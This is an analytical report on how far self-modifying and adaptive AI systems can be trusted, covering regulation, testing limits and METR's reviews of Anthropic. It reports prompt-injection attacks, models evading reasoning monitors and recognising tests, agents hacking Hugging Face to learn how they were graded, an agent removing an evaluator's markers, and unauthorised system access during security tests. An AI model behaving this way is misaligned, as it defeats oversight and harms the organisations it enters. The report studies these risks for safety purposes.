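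The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures reflects different definitions of sepsis as well as new patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but said that it defined sepsis by billing codes. These codes record that a hospital charged for treating sepsis, and they are a poor guide to when the illness began. A model can therefore score well against billing codes even if its warnings come too late to be useful, and testing it against those codes on more patients would not reveal the problem.

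### A screening trial with a better result

The evidence for AI in breast-cancer screening is much stronger. Gommers and colleagues (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, January 2026) report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms did not increase.

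The women's later diagnoses are a harder test. Cancers that came to light between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. By these figures, for every 100 such cancers in the ordinary group there were 88 in the AI group, while screening found about 282 cancers in the ordinary group and 363 in the AI group. Most of the additional cancers found by screening would therefore not have come to light before the next screening. Some may have been slow-growing tumours that screening found earlier, and some might never have caused harm.

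The Swedish trial differs from the sepsis study in what it tested as well as in its result. Wong and colleagues scored a model's past predictions, while the trial compared two complete ways of working, both involving radiologists. The radiologists could correct the AI, and the trial measured the combined outcome. Both groups came from the same screening programme over the same period, so the trial gives a fair estimate of the average benefit there. It does not establish that the system would do equally well with another country's scanners, or with a type of tumour so rare that only a handful of the women had it.

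### Average safety and rare situations on the road

Waymo's driverless cars have a record large enough to separate average performance from performance in rare situations. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Although Waymo did the analysis itself, small choices about the comparison are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

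On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

These facts are compatible because an average gives rare situations very little weight. Suppose one mile in 100,000 passes through a freeway closure, and crashes there are 1,000 times as frequent as elsewhere. The overall crash rate would rise by only about 1%, so a company could have an excellent average despite a serious weakness.

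More driving reduces the uncertainty only slowly, because only encounters with the situation count. If the cars had passed through 300 closures without a mistake, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Human drivers also misread road signs, but they do so separately. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so one gap in what it has learned can send several cars into the same closure. Shared software also means that one successful correction can fix the whole fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that one of Waymo's two recalls that month had no fix yet.

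The average is probably the right figure for someone choosing a ride across town, but rare cases matter more when deciding whether to let the cars onto a new kind of road or let a system change itself without supervision.

### Few recorded attacks

The public record shows little widespread harm from prompt injection, even though it has high success rates in the laboratory and attackers create rare situations on purpose. In 2025 Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's files, leak private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, and said no customers had been affected. GPT-Red's attack on the vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office also reached a working system, but OpenAI ran the attack itself.

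Older attacks on deployed models follow the same pattern. The threat matrix's *Case studies page* describes how two researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, used their own copy of Proofpoint's email filter to prepare malicious messages that then got past the real one. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* notes that they presented the work at a security conference in 2019. These cases show that such attacks can work against real products, but not how often criminals use them.

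Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that security professionals still rank prompt injection first. It led the list of top risks published on 4 August 2026 by OWASP, a non-profit security foundation, for the third year in a row, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. Misinformation, which needs no attacker, ranked seventh despite being among the most frequent causes of incidents. Leaks of sensitive information ranked second, which closely matched the incident record.

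OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injections, so few clean examples reach a public database. That is plausible, but a shortage of attackers would produce the same record. A rough formula for the number of public incidents makes the difficulty clear:

$$\text{incidents} = n \cdot s \cdot h \cdot q$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, $s$ the share that succeed, $h$ the share of successes that do harm, and $q$ the share of harmful cases that become public. Laboratory tests measure only $s$. Suppose a tenth of successes do harm and a tenth of those become public. A million attempts against a system with GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% attack success rate would then produce 21 public incidents, as would 10,000 attempts against a system with a 21% rate. We therefore can't use the count alone to tell a strong defence under heavy attack from a weak one that few people have attacked.

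The other terms are often smaller in the field than in a test. Test designers put something worth stealing within the agent's reach, while a real agent may have access to nothing valuable or no way to send it out. OWASP mainly advises keeping $h$ small by assuming that an injection will eventually succeed and restricting what the model can do and what its outputs can reach. Criminals also have easier methods, such as stolen passwords and ordinary phishing. As agents gain access to payments and company records, attacking them becomes more worthwhile. $n$ could then rise sharply without any change in the models, so a period with few incidents is weak evidence that the next will have few.

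### Failures that nobody counts

Whether a failure becomes public depends heavily on who can see it. Tay's failures appeared on Twitter, where anyone could take a screenshot. The sepsis model's missed cases were spread across hospital wards, and each looked like an ordinary late diagnosis until researchers reviewed the records. An agent that follows a hidden instruction to forward a file may leave a log entry that looks like normal work.

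Even a complete list of failures does not give a failure rate without a count of the systems or their use. Microsoft wrote in 2020 that it had seen a notable increase in attacks on commercial machine-learning systems over four years. But the number of such systems was also growing, so the increase does not show that any one of them had become more likely to be attacked. Similarly, the claim that the X-15 crash is the only fatal accident with adaptive flight control does not establish a low accident rate, because few crewed vehicles have ever had such a controller. Waymo and the Swedish trial can support much firmer conclusions because Waymo counted miles as well as crashes, and the trial counted women as well as cancers.

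With adaptive systems, someone also has to record which version was running. Waymo's 270 million miles were driven by successive releases of its software, but engineers can check which release was running during each mile. An agent that revises its memory after every task may never run as the same version twice, so most of its past failures would come from versions that no longer exist.

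## How regulators and developers restrict changes after approval

An approval, like a test score, applies to one version of a system, so a regulator that approves a learning system must also decide how to handle changes to it. The regulator can require a new approval for each version, approve a range of changes in advance, or allow changes and intervene when something goes wrong. AI companies face a similar choice about models that help build their own successors.

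### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

A US manufacturer generally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it significantly modifies a medical device. A manufacturer that retrains its model every few months would therefore face almost continuous review. In 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve future changes along with the device, through a document called a predetermined change control plan.

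Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should have three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another submission. Suitable changes include better accuracy or support for a new scanner. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan could not turn a pneumonia detector into a tuberculosis detector. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the main difference between the draft guidance and the first final version was the wider scope, which went from machine learning to AI in general.

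Suppose a company sells a model that finds pneumonia on X-rays, and its customers are about to buy a new scanner. The company's plan might let it retrain the model on images from that scanner and release the new version if it can show, with 95% confidence, that this version finds at least 88% of pneumonia cases. If the new version finds 900 of 1,000 fresh cases, the lower confidence limit is about 88.4%, and the company can release it. If it finds 890, the limit is 87.4%, and the company has to keep the old version or try again.

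Small choices in the wording of such a plan affect which updates pass. If the rule had instead allowed each version to be up to two points worse than the one before, ten updates could all pass and together lose 20 points. Without an error budget for repeated tests, a company that keeps trying is also likely to get a substandard version through by luck. Updates can also pass without being useful if the plan defines a correct answer badly. If Epic's sepsis model had come with a plan that measured success by billing codes, its updates could have passed without giving doctors earlier warnings.

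These plans do not necessarily produce devices that learn in use. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA observed that the AI devices it had authorised so far were typically "locked", meaning frozen. A manufacturer with a plan can still retrain in-house and ship another frozen version. The guidance allows updates that the software makes automatically and updates that differ between hospitals, but the manufacturer has to specify the tests beforehand. An early case was a program that guides users in taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in 2020 and noted in its 2021 action plan that the manufacturer had used a change plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) suggests that plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

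### Aviation: every version starts again

Aviation regulators allow less change after approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI (a frozen model), which is static in operation, from "learning" AI (an adaptive system), which continues to change.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI. The designer has to show that a system performs its function and that any failures are acceptable. A company may collect data in flight and retrain on it, but each new version goes through safety assurance again. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often companies can update.

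Methods for assuring the safety of neural networks in aviation are unfinished. Aviation engineers normally trace each piece of software back to a written requirement, but nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network. The FAA therefore decides what evidence it needs for each project, and it wants experience with functions whose failure would do little harm before moving on to critical ones.

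Learning AI poses a harder problem because the regulator cannot examine each version before it runs, so approval would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests that it may require new regulations, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification. The agency is concerned that a system may learn something inaccurate, or something true only in unusual conditions, and become less safe than the version it approved. This is the half of the error gap described at the start that comes from changes in the system, and experiments such as those of Press and colleagues give good reason to take it seriously.

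The Air Current notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first AI roadmap more than four years before the FAA did. The two agencies now take much the same position. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, and excludes learning in operation.

### The EU AI Act: learning systems with extra duties

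The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, permits high-risk systems to keep learning. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in many regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must include measures against poisoning, adversarial inputs and other attacks on a system's weaknesses.

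Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a lender that wrongly turns away applicants from one district never finds out whether they would have repaid, so retraining on its own records cannot correct the mistake. An accuracy test on those records would not reveal the problem either, so a separate duty makes sense. But the article sets no numerical limits, and the meaning of "as far as possible" depends heavily on technical standards and the assessor's judgement.

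Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment of the system. For systems that keep learning, however, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. This closely resembles the FDA's approach, except that the FDA reviews each plan itself, whereas providers carry out their own assessments for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. A provider could therefore write a broad list of permitted changes without prior outside approval, though authorities can intervene later.

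None of this has been tested in practice. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

A frozen model can still help its developers write code, run experiments and select training data for the next model. The company and its models together then behave somewhat like a self-modifying system, with people approving the steps, although no single model modifies itself. Medical and aviation rules do not cover this process because it happens within the company before any product exists.

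The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it speeds up development for several months so that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

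In July 2026, OpenAI reported that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached High. Four months later, one did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at this level that it has deployed externally. GPT-6.2 Sol, released on the same day, fell short of the threshold. (The word "externally" leaves open whether an unreleased model got there earlier.)

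When GPT-6.2 Astra reached High, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and alignment checks rather than withholding the model. However, it found that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting this openly but doubts that the safeguards would suffice when they mattered most. He accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage when they see both a model's reasoning and its actions. Even so, adding monitoring as models become more capable works only if the monitoring keeps up with them, and these results suggest that it is not.

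A 2025 version of Anthropic's policy set its equivalent threshold at two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024, and counted projected as well as observed speed-ups. In November 2026 the company decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not trigger the policy's category for this risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected strongly, because the evaluator METR had just estimated that AI research inside Anthropic was running about 1.9 times as fast as before. In its amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic then said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

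Both positions can be correct under a rule that counts projections, and METR used a different baseline from the one in the 2025 policy. But the episode shows how much room such thresholds leave for judgment. The FDA can check whether a model found 900 cases out of 1,000, but nobody can rerun a year of research without AI to see how much slower it would have been. The company making the estimate also faces the consequences of crossing the threshold.

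### A waiting period before models build models

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a simpler rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements, one of which is a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Under this limit, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Amodei still regards a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

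Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work.

A wait slows progress more when new models come more often. Suppose a company trains a stronger model every 120 days. With a 14-day wait, it can use each model for 106 days before training the next, or 88% of the time. A 60-day wait reduces this to 50%, and a 90-day wait to 25%. The company can use the previous model during the wait, so it loses only the difference between the two generations.

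That partly explains why the estimated effects are modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the proposal for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A wait of 60 to 90 days delayed full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version delayed the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay, during which other research continued, produced a delay of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model understates this slightly. All these figures are very uncertain, and those for the 60-to-90-day wait rest on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait, and would prefer an immediate pause in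 AI research and development while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, objects to the plan for the opposite reason. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him calling it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor large companies because start-ups can't afford to comply. Sacks argues that because the costs are fixed, a laboratory with one family of models can absorb them more easily than businesses that each run many small custom models, which can't afford them.

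The arithmetic behind this objection is sound. If each assessment cost $1 million, a developer with three large models would pay $3 million, and the owners of 500 small ones would pay $500 million in total. But Amodei's proposals are for frontier models and frontier companies, so the objection applies to small custom models only if lawmakers define "frontier" loosely. The objection is stronger for a new company approaching the frontier, which would have to pay for audits and embedded evaluators before it had much revenue. The waiting period is a weaker example of a fixed cost, since it imposes a delay and affects whoever has the strongest new model.

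A 90-day wait also requires no evidence. Unless the agency extends the period, a model could start work on its successor on day 91 without passing any additional test. The wait helps only if evaluators use it to look for faults, and some faults take much longer than 90 days to appear. According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that laboratories be required to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. This would require evidence, but the thresholds and safeguards are difficult to measure.

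### The costs of freezing and the limits of withdrawal

A frozen system has the great advantage of being the same one that was tested, but it goes out of date. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% when its training data is new and rises by half a percentage point a month as conditions change. If the developer retrains once a year and each approval takes six months, the training data of the model in use is between 6 and 18 months old, and the error rate averages 11%. With a pre-approved plan for immediate monthly updates, it would average about 5.3%. Even if one update in 50 were faulty and added 15 percentage points of error until the next update, the average would be only about 5.6%.

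The comparison could reverse if a faulty update stayed in place for years or caused a disaster in its first week. This makes aviation's strictness easier to defend, because the physics of flight changes slowly, so a frozen model loses relatively little, and one bad update could bring down an aircraft. The same strictness is harder to defend for a spam filter, because spammers constantly change their methods and a mistake usually means only a lost email. Freezing a model can also hurt security, because attackers can practise against a fixed target, as KataGo's adversaries did, and a known weakness stays open until the regulator approves the repair.

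Regulators combine the other approaches with monitoring and withdrawal, which let a system improve without waiting for approval. The FAA tracks approved systems in service, and California could bar Waymo's cars from freeways within days because the failures happened in public. The approach works badly when failures are hard to see or correct answers arrive late. It also requires an earlier version to restore. Restoring old parameters is easy, but repairing a poisoned memory without losing useful entries is much harder.

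Withdrawing a model is least effective when the model helps build other models. If a developer finds a serious fault six months after release, it can switch the model off, but code the model wrote and training data it selected may already be part of its successor. A waiting period addresses this problem because a fault found during the wait will not yet have spread to the next model.

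## The argument that unreliability limits trust in self-modifying systems

A regulator that restricts updates and a developer that waits before putting a new model to work rely on much the same argument. It has five steps:

1. Tests cover only some of the inputs that a system will meet.
2. Use changes the inputs and self-modification changes the system, so both move away from what developers tested.
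3. Errors in one version can pass into the next through the data, memory, tools or code that it leaves behind.
4. The checks on each change have limits of their own, and many of them are learned models.
5. People should therefore trust the system no further than the checks justify.

The first four steps are factual claims, and the experiments and theorems described earlier support each of them for at least some systems. Step 5 is a claim about what people ought to do. It is plausible only if "checks" covers every kind of evidence, including a long record of use and good reason to think that a failure would do little harm. For example, a music player that learns its owner's taste needs hardly any testing, because a bad guess only means that the owner skips a song.

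How much trust is left depends on how fast the system changes compared with how fast people can gather evidence about it. Most of the disagreement is about this comparison, which the steps of the argument don't settle.

### How the argument developed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, contains early versions of steps 1 and 4. In one example, a cleaning robot learns habits in an office that may be dangerous when it moves to a factory floor. The paper warns that a model can be confidently wrong in new conditions. It adds that a safety check may also depend on a learned model, such as a vision system that judges whether a path is clear, and so may fail without warning.

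Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues strengthened step 4 in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) by pointing out that a learned measure of success has to hold up when developers optimise a system against it, because optimisation finds the measure's mistakes much as an attacker would. In a later example, a Darwin Gödel Machine agent got a perfect score by removing the markers its evaluator used. Like the earlier paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was a research agenda and was not mainly about systems that rewrite themselves.

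Wang, Dorchen and Jin, who proved the capacity theorem described earlier, make the most explicit version of this argument for self-modifying systems. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), they argue that a test certifies only a snapshot of behaviour, so a self-modifying system must also stay "teachable", meaning that it can still learn from human corrections after any sequence of changes that its gate permits.

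Their main worry is an unusual form of step 3, in which each version is less able to accept correction than the last. In their simplest example, a system learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and its self-edits gradually reduce the weight on corrections. If each edit cut that weight by 10%, then after 20 edits a correction would have only 12% of its original effect. The system could still do its job well and pass its usual tests. Edits that raise task rewards could reduce the weight by accident, even if the system never deliberately resisted correction.

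Wang and colleagues support this with a small synthetic study and do not claim to have shown it in deployed systems. They also cite the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found, but those networks lost their ability to learn under a fixed training rule. The worry is therefore plausible but mostly untested. One check they propose is to measure how strongly a system responds to a batch of corrections after it has edited itself, which seems fairly easy to try.

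*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) surveys agents for power grids, vehicles, supercomputers and communication networks. It concludes that trustworthiness cannot be a static property of a model, partly because an agent's errors can accumulate as it repeatedly observes, acts and updates its memory. All four fields lack safety guarantees that hold under distribution shift and attack.

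Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand and control them. They caution that a widening gap does not show that control is already inadequate. Research on distribution shift shows how systems can fail, but it does not establish the probability of catastrophe. The same caution applies to all five steps of the argument.

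### Adaptation as the cure

Step 2 treats change as a source of risk, but a system that never changes also becomes less reliable as its environment changes. Jin and Lee (2025), in *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, argue that one-off robustness tests therefore give false reassurance. They borrow the term "antifragile" from the writer Nassim Taleb, who used it for things that improve under stress. They propose repeatedly exposing deployed systems to controlled versions of rare events, so that each exposure widens the range of conditions the systems can handle.

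Jin and Lee describe the cost of an outdated picture of the world with a robustness gap:

$$\Delta(t) = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_t)$$

Here $V$ is the total reward a plan earns in the real world, $\pi^*$ is the best plan, and $\pi_t$ is the plan that looks best according to the system's model at time $t$. Suppose the model overestimates the reward of $\pi_t$ by 10 points, misestimates that of $\pi^*$ by at most 2, and rates $\pi_t$ at most 3 points above $\pi^*$. Then $\pi^*$ actually earns at least $10 - 2 - 3 = 5$ points more than $\pi_t$. The system can close this gap by learning from new events, but not by planning more with the same wrong model.

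Jin and Lee prove that once an environment has at least three states and two steps, someone can construct a wrong picture of it that leads to disaster. They do not prove that any particular system has such a picture, so their further claim that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex settings goes beyond their theorem.

There is still a good case for adaptation when the feedback is good. The driving planner in *REINS* failed less often when it kept learning, and OpenAI's models became much harder to attack after training against GPT-Red. When the feedback is poor, adaptation can make things worse, as it did for the image classifiers that collapsed while learning from their own predictions. A system also can't learn from a disaster that destroys it. Jin and Lee accept this and want stress tests in simulated or small-scale settings, where failures are recoverable, with conventional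 safeguards as a backstop. Their argument against freezing systems therefore still depends on checks.

### Capable models and tests that look like tests

Another objection is that more capable models handle unfamiliar inputs better, which would make step 1 less important over time. They do for many kinds of input, and prompt injection now succeeds far less often against leading models than it did a year ago. But KataGo was superhuman at Go and still lost to a strategy that amateurs can learn, so capability does not guarantee robustness against someone looking for weaknesses.

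Greater capability also creates a new problem for testing, because a capable model may detect that it is being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes seems to. The difference between test and use is then itself a distribution shift. Signs of a test, such as an implausibly tidy company or a file full of obvious bait, are a spurious cue. During training they indicate that someone will grade the behaviour, and in real use they are mostly absent. A model can learn to behave differently when these signs are present, even if it has nothing like a plan to deceive.

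A small calculation shows how badly this could distort a result. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of test cases and always behaves well in those. If its failure rate in unrecognised cases is $f$, the test will measure

$$f_{\text{test}} = (1-a)\,f$$

A measured rate of 0.2% would mean a real rate of 1% if the model recognised 80% of the cases, and 20% if it recognised 99%.

This is a worst case, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. However, $a$ is hard to measure. Researchers can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, but the model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its safety case the possibility that awareness of testing is more common than the company believes.

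Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models ran without their usual security safeguards, which is standard practice in such tests. A model that misbehaved only in tests could therefore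 still cause real harm.

### Containing errors and comparing them with human mistakes

Staged release and rollback are meant to stop errors from spreading, which would weaken step 3. A company gives a new version to a few users, watches for problems and restores the old version if it finds any. This works well for common faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose a system handles a million tasks a day and the company first sends 1% of them to the new version for a week. A fault that affects one task in 100,000 has about an even chance of not appearing in those 70,000 tasks. After full release, it would appear about ten times a day.

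Rollback also depends on someone noticing the fault. One of the four Claude incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included this incident. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. By August, the company had built a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5. In seven months, a system that changes every week could pass an error through about 30 versions.

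When models help build other models, the most important stage is internal use, before any release to customers. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards for internal use. Faults can spread to other models at this stage, and a cautious public release comes too late to prevent that.

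Human engineers also make mistakes, and their successors inherit the faulty code, which is a good reason to hold people and AI systems to the same standard. If an AI system makes fewer mistakes on the same work, it is the better choice. However, it can still introduce more faults in total if it makes many more changes. If engineers make 100 changes a month and 2% are faulty, they introduce two faults. A system that makes 1,000 changes with half that fault rate introduces ten. If reviewers can examine only 200 changes a month, the other 800 go unreviewed. A second AI system could review them, but it may share the first system's blind spots if both are built on the same model.

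### Cheaper proofs

The limits in step 4 would matter less if developers could replace tests with proofs. Formal proofs have been too laborious for most software, but AI is reducing the work they require. This could help a great deal with changes that have a precise goal. If an agent rewrites a slow tool, the goal might be that the new version gives the same output as the old one for every permitted input. A proof of this would cover even the inputs no tester thought of. Proofs could also protect the gate, for example by showing that an agent's code cannot write to the files that hold its test results.

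Someone still has to specify what to prove. Tumours and fair loan decisions have no mathematical definition, so nobody can formally state what it means for a medical or lending model to be correct. A certificate can show that such a model's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. A proof based on a poor definition, such as Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis, would be of little use.

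Making proofs easier to produce therefore strengthens the checks on tools, code and access much more than the checks on learned judgement. This is a reason to let systems change the parts that developers can specify and to be stricter about changes to the rest.

### Three conclusions that need different steps

People use the argument to support at least three conclusions, which need different premises.

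| Conclusion | Steps it needs | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable self-modification is impossible | A much stronger form of step 4 | Every possible check fails on the changes that real systems make |
| Self-modification is unsafe without outside checks | Steps 1 to 4 | The system's own checks share its errors or are open to its interference, and failure could do serious harm |
| Self-modification should be limited in speed and scope | All five | Changes arrive faster than outside checks can assess them |

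The evidence does not support the claim of impossibility, and none of the researchers discussed in this section defends it. Systems have already improved themselves by large margins on measured tasks. The theorems rule out an automatic gate that judges every possible change correctly, but they allow a cautious gate that rejects whatever it cannot verify.

The case for outside checks is much stronger. Wang and colleagues support a version of it. They want a gate on every self-edit that protects the system's ability to learn from corrections. The system must also have no access to the check. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation was grading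 them. The AI safety community has largely treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment, while Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that view and the cybersecurity community's. Either way, developers can't rely on test scores if the agents taking the test can find out how it works.

Amodei's proposed waiting period and Lifland's call for a longer one both apply the case for limiting speed to companies whose models help build new ones. Aviation regulators go further, while Sengupta's SEA limits scope by freezing the main model. The case for a speed limit would weaken if outside checks became fast enough to keep up. A series of reviews by METR gives the best public evidence on whether they are keeping up.

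### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's models posed little risk, but has found the company's evidence weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

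Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similar judgement for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic's models as of July posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

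Limited capability is a good reason for trust under step 5, but it stops applying as models improve, and someone must also establish how limited a model is. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the tests. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure in open-ended research. METR concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

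That kind of reassurance is becoming harder to give. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend also holds inside Anthropic, its best model in early December could handle tasks about two and a half times as long as its best model could in mid-July, when the models in the October review were current.

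METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace of research directly. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. On a simple reading, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

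The size of the speed-up is quite uncertain. The figure of 1.9 mentioned earlier was METR's main benchmark estimate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced it to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so messier research may have sped up less. However, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

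Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but privately gave a central estimate just below a doubling and called a higher figure plausible. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

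These findings support the premise that changes are arriving faster than outside checks can assess them, at least at one company. During the eleven weeks of METR's investigation, Anthropic would have made about as much progress as it used to make in 22 weeks. People still approve the steps, so models are not rewriting themselves without supervision, and METR did not find that the faster pace had caused a catastrophe or was about to. AI may also speed up checking, and if it does so as much as it speeds up the rest of AI research, assurance need not fall further behind. But the October review found that assurance was already inadequate for July's models.
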